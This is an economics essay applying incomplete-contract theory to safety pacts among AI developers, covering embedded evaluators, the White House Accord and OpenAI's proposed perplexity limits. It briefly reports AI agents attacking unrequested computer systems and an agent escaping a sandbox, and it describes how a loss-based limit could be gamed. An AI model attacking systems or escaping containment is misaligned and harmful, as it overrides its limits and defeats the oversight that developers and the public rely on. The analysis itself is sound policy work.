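# Incomplete-contract theory and safety agreements among AI developers: which assumptions fail and which predictions hold

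## What incomplete-contract theory assumes and predicts

Incomplete-contract theory is a branch of economics about contracts that do not specify, in enforceable terms, what each party must do in every situation that may arise. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete in this sense. Economists use the theory to study who gets to decide when the contract does not cover a situation, and how the prospect of a later dispute over that gap changes what the parties do beforehand.

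The formal version of incomplete-contract theory goes back to the early summer of 1983, when the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked why one firm would ever buy another when it could simply sign a contract with it. Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson had already written about this question, but without a formal model. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2016) recalled ten days of intensive work on such a model. In the published version of the lecture, he asked more broadly what the limits of contracts are and why firms exist.

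An agreement among AI developers to limit, slow or check their work for safety also leaves things out. Here, a pact means any such agreement or any set of matching public promises. The theory was developed for other relationships, typically those between a printer and a publisher, or a power station and the coal mine next to it. It is still a natural place to start, because often everyone involved can see whether a company kept a safety promise but nobody can prove it. Researchers have already applied the theory to AI for other purposes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goals that a designer writes into a machine to an incomplete contract, and Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, apply the theory to software agents that deal with one another. Neither paper concerns promises between AI companies.

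### Why contracts leave things out

Economists measure real agreements against an ideal, the complete contingent contract, which is enforceable and specifies what follows from every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show how easily an ordinary bargain falls short of it. A promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The parties surely had some view about both cases but did not write it down.

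In *Incomplete Contracts*, a survey of the field, Tirole (1999) gives the usual reasons why contracts are incomplete. People cannot foresee everything, what they can foresee may be too costly to describe in full, and a court has to understand the terms and check the facts before it can enforce a contract. He adds that economists invoke these costs more often than they model them. His example is the lecture on which the survey is based. He agreed to give it without knowing what he would say, and nothing defined a proper lecture beyond a vague and rather unenforceable intent.

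Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately. They may expect to know more later and prefer to settle the matter then, or they may trust a judge with better information to fill the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also note that a party may avoid proposing a clause because doing so would reveal something it wants to hide. For example, a developer that privately expects its next model to cross a danger threshold would have good reason not to bring up that threshold when negotiating a safety pact.

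When economists call a contract "incomplete", they mean the contractual instrument, which is the text that the parties signed. Lawyers would object to the word. Kornhauser and MacLeod (2010), in *Contracts between Legal Persons*, distinguish the instrument from the contract, which is the set of obligations that results once a court applies the law to that text. A court cannot decline to decide because the text is silent, so in the legal sense every event has some obligation attached to it, although perhaps not one that either party would have chosen.

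### Observable and verifiable

Suppose that laboratories A and B have each promised to test new models thoroughly, before release, for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Staff from A watch B's tests for a week. B's testers put the standard questions to the model, accept its first refusals without trying the obvious ways around them, and leave early. Both laboratories now know that B's testing was half-hearted. But B's report lists tests that B really ran and scores that the model really got, and A's complaint is weak evidence because A is a competitor and might have complained either way. A judge with only the report and the complaint cannot tell whether B made little effort or tested carefully and found nothing.

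The quality of B's testing is observable, meaning that the parties know it, but it is not verifiable, because they cannot prove it to the outside body that enforces the contract. In the standard theory, that body is a court. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992) credit Grossman and Hart (1986) with first drawing this distinction. In Grossman and Hart's paper, *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, a typical example of something unverifiable is the effort a manager puts into building a well-run firm. The same problem arises in employment. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) point out that a contract that pays for performance is enforceable only if courts can verify the performance, and that good verifiable measures are hard to find.

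Huang and colleagues express this idea by sorting all possible states of the world into cells. The enforcer can tell which cell the world is in but cannot tell apart the states inside it, so a contract can attach only one rule to each cell. The lazy week and the careful week sit in the same cell, so the contract must treat B the same way after either one.

Verifiability therefore depends on the enforcer as well as on the fact. An enforcer is anyone who can impose a consequence for breach. It could be a court, but an arbitrator with technical staff and B's complete logs might well be able to tell the two weeks apart. Observability is a strong condition too. If A's staff had stayed at home, only B would have known about its laziness, and most of the early models would not apply, because they assume that all parties know the same things.

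### A worthwhile investment that nobody makes

Unverifiable facts do damage well before any dispute arises. The standard illustration is the hold-up problem, and small numbers are enough to show it.

Laboratory A can spend, say, $40 million on fitting its monitoring software to laboratory B's models. The result would be worth $60 million to B and nothing to anyone else. That is more than it costs, so A should do the work. But once the software exists, A has already spent the $40 million, and the two still have to agree on a price. Without a deal, the software is useless to A and unavailable to B, so their bargaining positions are equal and they split the $60 million equally. A receives $30 million and ends up $10 million worse off than if it had done nothing. A foresees this and does not build the software, even though B would have paid $45 million for it, which would have left both better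 off.

An investor who expects to receive half of a value v will spend c only if c is less than v/2, but the investment is worth making whenever c is less than v. If v is 60, investments that cost between 30 and 60 are therefore worth making but are not made. A's investment costs 40, so A would need at least two thirds of the value to cover it.

Fixing the price beforehand would solve the problem only if a court could tell whether the software works. If B promised 50 on delivery of working software, each side would come out 10 ahead. Both laboratories will know whether the software catches what it should on B's models, but suppose that no judge could establish it. B could then accept good software, call it useless and refuse to pay, or A could deliver useless software and demand the 50. Paying in advance would not help, because A would keep the money whether or not it tried. Sharing the cost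 would not work either if most of it is hard thinking by A's best engineers. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, set such sharing agreements aside on similar grounds, since effort and training costs may be as hard to verify as the benefits.

### Control rights

Grossman and Hart's answer was to distinguish specific rights, which a contract spells out, from residual control rights, which are the rights to decide how an asset is used wherever the contract is silent. If a publisher's contract with a printer covers one print run and the book sells well, the owner of the press decides whether to print a second. Grossman and Hart more or less define ownership as holding these residual control rights.

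Their model has two dates. At the start the managers of two firms sign a contract, which can do nothing except assign ownership and move money. Each manager then makes an investment that the other can see and no court can verify. Later it becomes clear which operating decisions matter. (In their example a power station burns coal from the mine next door, and only after the boiler is in place do the parties learn which impurity in the coal will harm it.) The owner of each asset has the right to make those decisions, but the managers can also bargain over them at no cost, and they split equally whatever the bargain adds. Each manager therefore receives what it would have had without a deal, plus half of the gain from dealing. Write V for the value with a deal, and d for each side's fallback without one. Then A's payoff, before subtracting its investment, is

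d(A) + ½ × [V − d(A) − d(B)].

With V at 60 and both fallbacks at zero, this gives the payoff of 30 in the hold-up example. Suppose instead that A owns the software and could sell an adapted version elsewhere for 30 if talks with B broke down. A's payoff becomes 30 + ½ × (60 − 30) = 45, which covers the building cost of 40, so A builds the software. A never makes the outside sale, but having the right to make it is enough, as long as the sale would bring in more than 20. The fallback must come from the investment itself. An asset that earned A 30 whether or not it built the software would make A richer but give it no more reason to build.

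Grossman and Hart make the same point in terms of the incentive to invest a little more. When choosing how much to invest, each manager gives half the weight to the outcome that would follow if talks failed, even though in the model they never fail. Ownership affects investment by changing that hypothetical outcome. But giving residual rights to one party takes them away from the other. If A bought B, A could collect the whole 60, but B's managers would need A's agreement to benefit from their own investments and might invest less. So it can be best for one firm to control everything when the other's investment is insensitive to the open decisions, and for the firms to stay separate when each firm's investment depends mainly on decisions about its own assets.

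Hart and Moore extended the argument to any number of people and narrowed the owner's rights to one, the power to exclude others from the asset. A chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one passenger and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the passenger. An equal split gives the chef 80, which is less than the 100 spent, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the passenger owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced and has no part in the bargaining. The chef can then expect 120 and learns the cuisine. Hart and Moore conclude from a general model of this kind that an asset should belong to a person without whom it is useless, and that assets which only work together should have one owner. They also find that no more than one person should hold a veto over an asset, at least where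 the investments are in people's skills.

### Renegotiation

Besides ownership, a contract might solve the hold-up problem. The two laboratories could agree that A presents its software and B either takes it and pays 50, or refuses it and pays nothing. After a refusal, the two may never trade again. No judge has to assess the software. B will refuse worthless software but take working software, because paying 50 for something worth 60 is better than getting nothing. A builds working software because it can count on being paid 50 for it. Tirole describes a contract of this sort between a research unit and its customer.

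The weak point is the ban on further trade. Suppose the software works and B refuses it anyway. The ban now keeps both sides from 60 of value that they both want, so they agree to drop it and split the 60. B gets 30, where accepting would have left it with 10, so B will always refuse, and A is back to expecting 30 for its 40. Changing the terms later by consent is called renegotiation, and it includes waiving a punishment that would hurt everyone.

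Hart and Moore made the problem central in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), which studied contracts with built-in procedures for revising the price. They found that the parties' freedom to rescind the contract and write a new one severely limits what such procedures can do. In Tirole's research example, if the parties can renegotiate and cannot describe the innovation in advance, no contract will secure the inventor more than half of the innovation's value. The inventor would get the same half by bargaining without a contract.

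Economists still disagree about whether a court would release the parties from a commitment not to renegotiate. Tirole presents the disagreement as a dialogue between two theorists. One argues that a court that can commit to enforcing contracts can also commit to blocking renegotiation, just as courts send people to prison even when doing so no longer benefits anyone. The other replies that no court would stop a trade that both sides want, and that a court would struggle to distinguish such a trade from a new, unrelated one.

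A more basic objection starts from the models' assumption that rational parties can work out what each outcome would be worth to them, even though they may be unable to describe the future. Tirole argues that this is often enough for them to do as well as if they could describe everything. They would use a message game, in which they report what they know, with payments arranged to reward telling the truth. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, complain that most papers in the field appeal to transaction costs instead of deriving their simple contracts. According to a VoxEU column, this criticism is why almost none of Hart's recent work at the time of his 2016 Nobel Prize dealt with residual control rights.

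### What the hold-up example takes for granted

Simple as it is, the software story rests on four assumptions, and each of them does some work in the arithmetic.

Incomplete-contract theory assumes a court that enforces verifiable terms. In the example, the court cannot judge the software, but it enforces the rest of the arrangement. It stops B from copying A's code and makes B hand over the 30 once the two have agreed on it. Without that enforcement, A could not count on the 30 and would have even less reason to invest. Hart and Moore explicitly assume that the parties can enforce whatever allocation of control they agree on, and they rule out secret transfers of assets. Real courts have more to do than the models suggest. An earlier version of the essay by Kornhauser and MacLeod describes a judge who must find out what happened, work out what the contract required in those circumstances,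 and then deal with the breach. The later version adds that economists sometimes assume more than the law provides, notably when a contract requires a person to act in a particular way. Tirole notes that judges may not make the effort or have the background to understand a case.

The figure of 30 also depends on there being two parties, who split 60 equally. If a third developer's consent were necessary, an equal split would give A only 20, and nobody would undertake projects costing between 20 and 30 either. Hart and Moore extend the theory to more parties by giving each person the Shapley value, which is the average of what that person adds on joining a group, taken over every order in which its members could join. They still assume that bargaining is costless and always ends in an efficient deal. The example also assumes that the software matters only to A and B, so their 60 is its entire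 value.

The theory also treats each party as a single rational actor, as when A looks ahead, compares 30 with 40 and declines. Grossman and Hart assume that one manager runs each firm and receives everything it earns, and they call this assumption extreme. Kornhauser and MacLeod likewise give companies well-defined goals, but they observe that a corporation acts only through individuals, and that only some of what those individuals do counts as the corporation's act. The rationality assumption also requires both laboratories to agree that the software is worth 60. If B sincerely valued it at 35, it would regard 17.5 as a fair half. Tirole suspects that such differences are normal for new ventures, because people judge them by analogy with past ones and choose different analogies.

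Last, the example presupposes a lawful agreement within one legal order. "Pay 50 on delivery" is enforceable only if the law allows A and B to make that bargain and one court can rule on it with finality. Grossman and Hart say in a footnote that they ignore legal barriers to penalty clauses. One of the theorists in Tirole's conversation objects that the ban on further trade presumes a centralized court system, since the parties could otherwise register a second agreement with a different court or arbitrator. And if the law treated the sale of the software as void, A could not rely even on the 30.

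### Eight predictions

From these models and their close relatives come eight predictions about how parties to an agreement behave.

1. Written terms track what the enforcer can verify. Parties write firm obligations about facts that a court could establish, and leave the rest vague or unmentioned.
2. Other promises hold only if the future outweighs the temptation. A party keeps a promise that no court will enforce when breaking it would cost more in later dealings than it brings in now; economists call an informal agreement of this kind, within a continuing relationship, a relational contract.
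3. Control of assets decides what the terms leave open. The owner chooses, and everyone else has to bargain with the owner.
4. Parties renegotiate mutually harmful threats away. When the moment comes to carry out a punishment that would hurt all of them, they agree to drop it and share what they save.
5. Message games can stand in for verification. If several parties know a fact, and it still affects what they want, suitable payments can induce them to reveal it.
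6. In the basic model, more verifiable information never hurts. The parties can always write a contract that ignores it.
7. Breach with full damages can be efficient. A party for whom performance has become too expensive can pay for the other's loss and walk away, and neither is worse off than if it had performed.
8. Parties bargain to the terms that maximise their joint gain. As long as money can pass between them, they can divide a larger total so that each does better.

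Grossman and Hart model a single transaction and leave out reputation, so prediction 2 comes from later work on repeated relationships. Prediction 7 comes from the economics of contract law, a neighbouring field that studies the remedies courts give. Kornhauser and MacLeod open their essay with the best-known precursor to prediction 7, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that the duty to keep a contract amounts to a prediction that you must pay damages if you break it.

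In the software example, suppose instead that a court can verify whether the software works, and that A must deliver it for 50 to B, who values it at 60. Before A starts, the cost of the work rises to 75. If A performs, it loses 25 and B gains 10. If A breaks the contract and pays B the 10 it would have gained, B is as well off and A loses only 10. Breach saves 15, the amount by which the cost exceeds the software's value to B. The argument shares the four assumptions of the hold-up example: a court can measure B's loss and collect the money, the whole loss falls on B, each company acts on its own calculation, and that court considers the contract lawful.

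## What AI developers have promised one another by December 2026

By December 2026 the leading AI developers had published many safety promises, but they had made hardly any of them to one another. Incomplete-contract theory assumes two parties who each owe the other something, so before applying it one has to ask who promised what to whom.

Laboratories A and B could each promise to test new models thoroughly before release. If A announces that it will do this whatever B does, the promise is unilateral. If B announces the same policy a week later, the promises are parallel. Both laboratories have promised the same conduct, but to the public rather than to each other. Either could instead promise it to a government, which would then have some standing to complain. The promises are mutual only if A promises to test in return for B's promise to test. If B then neglects its testing, it breaks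 an agreement with A. Under parallel promises, A could resent B's neglect and stop its own testing, but B would not have broken any promise to A.

Only mutual promises resemble the contracts in the theory, but developers and governments also use the word "commit" for other things. Anthropic's chief executive speaks of "committing" to something his company offered alone, the White House says that companies "committed" to voluntary standards, and OpenAI's leaders use "commitment" for something they would like every laboratory to accept.

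### Anthropic's promises and the three steps

In mid-2026 Anthropic said that it expected to slow or pause its work if other developers verifiably did the same. Even if read as a promise rather than a forecast, such a statement does not oblige a developer to slow down first. Suppose developers A and B both sincerely adopt this policy. They keep their word whether both slow down or neither does, so a slowdown requires one of them to move first or both to agree on a date. And because the policy requires verification, A never has to slow down if it has no way to check on B.

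In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a plan in September that begins with checking. He gave two reasons for slowing the pace at which AI improves. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He did not ask anyone to stop training models.

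His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives continuing, employee-like access to embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors from groups such as METR. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
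2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic promised only the first step, and did so unilaterally. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the essay the same day, but their support doesn't commit them to any particular act. Press reports have also described safety work between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which might lead to mutual promises but does not by itself oblige any of them to slow down.

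Embedded evaluators directly address the gap between what people know and what they can prove. An evaluator working inside B could have reported the lazy week of testing. But evaluators can't enforce an agreement, so their reports are of limited use until somebody can act on them.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators by November. He proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He described Anthropic's own measures as first steps that it hoped to formalise. He called a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build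 AI safely.

Anthropic has not promised any other developer that it will keep its embedded evaluators. Amodei describes an informal pressure, the "Race to the Top", that might partly substitute for enforcement by a court. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. His account warrants some skepticism because he is describing his own company's good influence. The pressure also works only on practices that job candidates can see. For example, a candidate can find out whether a company has embedded evaluators but can hardly find out whether it shows them everything.

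### A promise to the White House

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The title uses President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, and the commitments are voluntary. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. (The White House's December statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, where earlier reports list xAI.)

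The two-page document describes four layers of control. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

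These commitments all concern each company's internal practices. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which requires them to deal with one another. But agreeing to meet does not commit them to accept any resulting standards.

Mascellino reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A company that ignored them might therefore bring regulation closer, which would hurt the company but also the rest of the industry.

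The Accord originally had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and it settled some deadlines when it met the companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes softer wording for the January item: each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of that month to review compliance.

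Most of these promises are for acts that an outsider could confirm, such as having an auditor on 31 December. It is harder to confirm how thorough the auditor is, and the company being audited hires the auditor. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A signatory could therefore meet every deadline and learn very little about its models.

### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

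On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed something more like a contract. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before it passes each threshold.

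Supporters of shared rules want to keep cautious laboratories from falling behind, and they offer OpenAI's experience as evidence. In September the company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment. OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It acted alone and could not expect rivals to give anything in return, which is the usual argument for making such promises mutual.

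The proposal is still far from a finished contract. Constantin notes that it does not specify where to set the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. If every developer signed it as it stands, they would have what lawyers call an agreement to agree.

It is also unclear whether the promises would be mutual. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set out the underlying idea a week earlier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his counterpart at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan (2026), takes it to mean that laboratories could each adopt "common limits" and commit individually not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Those promises would be parallel, whereas Altman and Brockman's call for laboratories to agree on limits sounds mutual. The numerical limits could be identical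 in both versions, but only mutual promises would give one laboratory a grievance of its own when another crossed a limit.

### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's candidate measure for a limit on capability is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A lower loss means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum loss.

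On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's internal scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued for using the measure to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model's predictions of the next fragment of text were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely options.

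Perplexity appeals to anyone drafting a pact because it is a single number that OpenAI has tracked since at least 2019. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls it a natural metric for setting limits. Another METR commentator he quotes prefers limiting perplexity to limiting computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. Altman tied the idea to the Accord, under which the companies had already agreed to establish standards.

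OpenAI chose to give up something of commercial value by publishing its scores, which rivals could not previously observe. Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and others to publish theirs, and on 4 December Kaplan released Anthropic's curve without any contract requiring it, saying that he was responding in kind.

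The rest of Kaplan's reply argued that pretraining loss is a poor basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives his three objections: pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs, can greatly change a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss.

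In his figures, GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, where higher means more capable. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, and scores 137, while o3 has a loss of about 0.902 and scores 149. A pact banning any model with a loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5. A pretraining limit set just above GPT-4 would therefore have allowed most of what OpenAI built in that time, including its shift to reasoning models. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, so the same limit would constrain OpenAI much more today.

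In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose over time at 52% of the speed of the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, assuming that his result carries over to closed models, which he doubts. A binding cap would also shift money and talent to the other stages of training, and his data come from a period when no such cap existed. Halving the speed would still be a large effect for a pact, so his estimate does not rule out the proposal, but it does mean that a limit on perplexity alone would slow developers without stopping them at any particular level of danger.

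The objection that matters most to a contract theorist is that developers could game the loss floor. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and the loss is an average per token. Suppose a model's total loss on a test passage is 800 and its software cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens. The reported loss is 0.80, which would break a floor of 0.85. If the developer switches to software that cuts the same passage into 900 longer tokens, and the model predicts the passage as well as before, the reported loss rises to 800/900, or about 0.89, and the model complies. Measuring the loss per character would close this loophole, but others would remain. For instance, a developer could leave some computer code out of the pretraining data and train the model on it later.

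The laboratories also lack a common scale, because each measures loss on its own private code. As oaoage reports, they can compare the slopes of their loss curves but not the levels. A pact that limits how fast each laboratory's loss may fall requires only slopes, whereas a common ceiling would require comparable levels. Such a limit would also be closer to the speed limits in Amodei's legislative principles. But it would preserve the lead of whichever laboratory is ahead when the pact begins, and those behind might reasonably refuse to sign.

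The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange may suggest. By Kaplan's account, Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan also wants several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief adds that Kaplan raised outside checks by evaluators embedded in the laboratories, which neither of OpenAI's essays mentions. The companies differ over how far to rely on one simple number. A set of measures is harder to game than perplexity alone, but it leaves more room for dispute, since somebody has to define each measure and decide what happens when the measures conflict.

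The same difficulty arises in a pact based on computing power. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that slows progress when companies obey it, survives attempts to relabel work, and lets reasonable experts agree on most cases. Counting everything an AI company does meets all three aims, but they reject that definition because companies could then not use their remaining computing power for safety research, and because they want to leave room for outsiders to use the models. Each exemption makes the rule more sensible but also gives companies another boundary to dispute. Westover and Sheffield accept this and would rather count too much than too little.

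Public debate has mostly been about how to tell when a developer reaches a limit. Deciding when it may go past the limit could be harder. Under OpenAI's proposal, the first threshold depends on whether people can still monitor what models do, and a developer that puts little effort into testing its monitoring will find few failures. This problem would remain even if the parties agreed on a perfect measure of capability.

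### The arrangements and the theory's assumptions

The last four columns of the table follow the four assumptions of the hold-up example. None of the arrangements has a court behind it.

| Arrangement | Kind of promise | Court or other enforcer | Who is involved | Who acts for each company | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Unilateral | None; evaluators can check and report | Anthropic and its evaluators | Chief executive promises, staff carry it out | No agreement between rivals |
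| Anthropic's expectation of slowing if others do | Unilateral and conditional | None | Anthropic, but the condition depends on its rivals | Someone must judge whether the condition holds | No agreement unless rivals accept it as an offer |
| White House Accord | To a government | None; Trump calls it morally binding | Six companies and the US government | Executives sign, board committees review | Voluntary, with no new regulation |
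| OpenAI's capability limits | Parallel or mutual, still a proposal | None named | Potentially every frontier developer | Leaders propose, researchers measure | Open, both between rivals and across borders |
| Amodei's second and third steps | Mutual, still a proposal | Governments, if they act | Companies first, then states | Companies and governments | Some coordination needs government support; the third step spans several legal orders |

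## When no court enforces the agreement

A fact is verifiable only to a particular enforcer, and no judge or arbitrator enforces the pacts of late 2026. Since A has nobody to whom it could prove that B did its week of testing carelessly, it is more useful to ask who can see that B has broken its word and what they can do about it.

A breach has consequences for B only if someone who sees it can act on it or tell someone who will. A's visiting staff saw the lazy week, and A can retaliate by neglecting its own tests. An embedded evaluator could report the week but not punish B for it. B's customers could hurt B badly by leaving, but they see almost nothing.

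### Agreements that enforce themselves

Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if the parties keep it without a court, only because they value their future dealings with each other. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) states that a party stops cooperating if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing. His 1987 chapter of the same name explains that the parties judge for themselves whether someone has broken the agreement, and that the injured party's only recourse is to end it. Nobody rules on whether the breach was deliberate or accidental. If one of developer B's models crosses an agreed limit by mistake, developer A has to decide alone whether that counts as a breach.

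Telser also applied the rule to groups of sellers, to find out when competing is more profitable than colluding. The same rule therefore applies to price-fixing cartels, which is one reason a safety pact between competitors can look suspicious to outsiders.

MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) worked this idea out for employment. A firm that can't write an enforceable contract for good work promises a bonus instead, and the employee has to trust it. If the job lasts for only one period, the firm has no reason to pay once the work is done, so the employee, foreseeing this, does nothing. If the job continues, a firm that doesn't pay loses the employee's future effort, so the promise can hold. They also found that, with suitable timing of payments, the lack of a legally enforceable agreement doesn't further limit what the firm and employee can achieve.

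*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) later extended the idea beyond the workplace by comparing informal agreements inside firms with those between firms. It also took into account who owns the assets. An owner can walk away with an asset, so ownership changes how tempting it is to break a promise. Levin's 2003 model of relational contracts also allows for effort that the other side can't observe.

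### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, have agreed to slow down their most dangerous research. Each laboratory earns 10 per period, say a quarter, if both keep the pact. A laboratory that breaks it while the other keeps it earns 16 in that period. The other then finds out, and from the next period on they race and earn 6 each per period. These payoffs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real ones, which would include everything a laboratory's leaders care about, from revenue to the chance of a catastrophe.

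Future payoffs count for less than present ones. The discount factor, δ, is the value today, between 0 and 1, of one unit of benefit next period. B compares two streams:

- keeping the pact: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)
- breaking it now: 16 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 16 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ), B keeps the pact if 10 ≥ 16(1 − δ) + 6δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.6. With C for the payoff when both keep the pact, D for the defector's payoff and P for the payoff from racing, the general condition is

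δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

B gains 6 today and gives up 4 in every later period. When δ is 0.6, those later losses have a present value of exactly 6.

The formula shows what could make a pact easier to sustain. If the laboratories feared racing so much that it was worth 0 to them, the threshold would fall to 0.375. Baker and colleagues' point about ownership applies to D, the payoff from breaking the pact. If an outside company owned the chips that both laboratories use and would cut off a defector quickly, so that breaking the pact was worth only 12, the threshold would be one third.

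Laboratories that meet the condition may still fail to form a pact. A laboratory that holds back while its rival races earns less than the 6 it would earn by racing too, say 2. So if each expects the other to race, both race, however patient they are. MacLeod and Malcomson found the same in their model of a labour market, where firms and workers who don't trust each other's promises leave profitable jobs unfilled.

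The two laboratories are also unlikely to be equal. Suppose δ is 0.7 and A is ahead, so A would earn 8 in a race and B only 4. A now needs a δ of at least 0.75, so it will break the pact, while B needs only 0.5 and would keep it. But B could pay A 1 at the end of every period in which A has kept the pact. A would then gain 5 by cheating but lose 3 in every later period, a loss worth 7 today. A therefore keeps the pact, and B is still better off paying.

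MacLeod and Malcomson (2023), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, give the general version of the condition. If the two sides can pay each other, only the sum of their future gains has to be large enough. AI developers do not pay each other to hold back, and antitrust law might not let them, so in practice each developer's own future gains have to be large enough.

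The threat to race forever also has a weakness. After a breach, the two laboratories together earn 12 a period by racing but could earn 20 under the pact. Both would rather forgive and start again, and if B expects forgiveness, the threat doesn't deter it. MacLeod and Malcomson describe a remedy that van Damme found in 1989 and Levin applied to relational contracts. The parties resume cooperation on terms that give the future gains to the victim. In the original example, with equal laboratories and a δ of 0.9, B would pay up to 40 to restart the pact, because an extra 4 a period is worth 40. A has no reason to waive the payment, and a fine of 7 would be enough to make the breach unprofitable. This remedy also requires payments between competitors.

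### When the contest may end

In the analysis so far, the two laboratories deal with each other forever. Economists deliberately build their models this way. In MacLeod and Malcomson's model, the firm and worker live forever. In Baker and colleagues' model, the parties "die together at a random date", which is mathematically equivalent.

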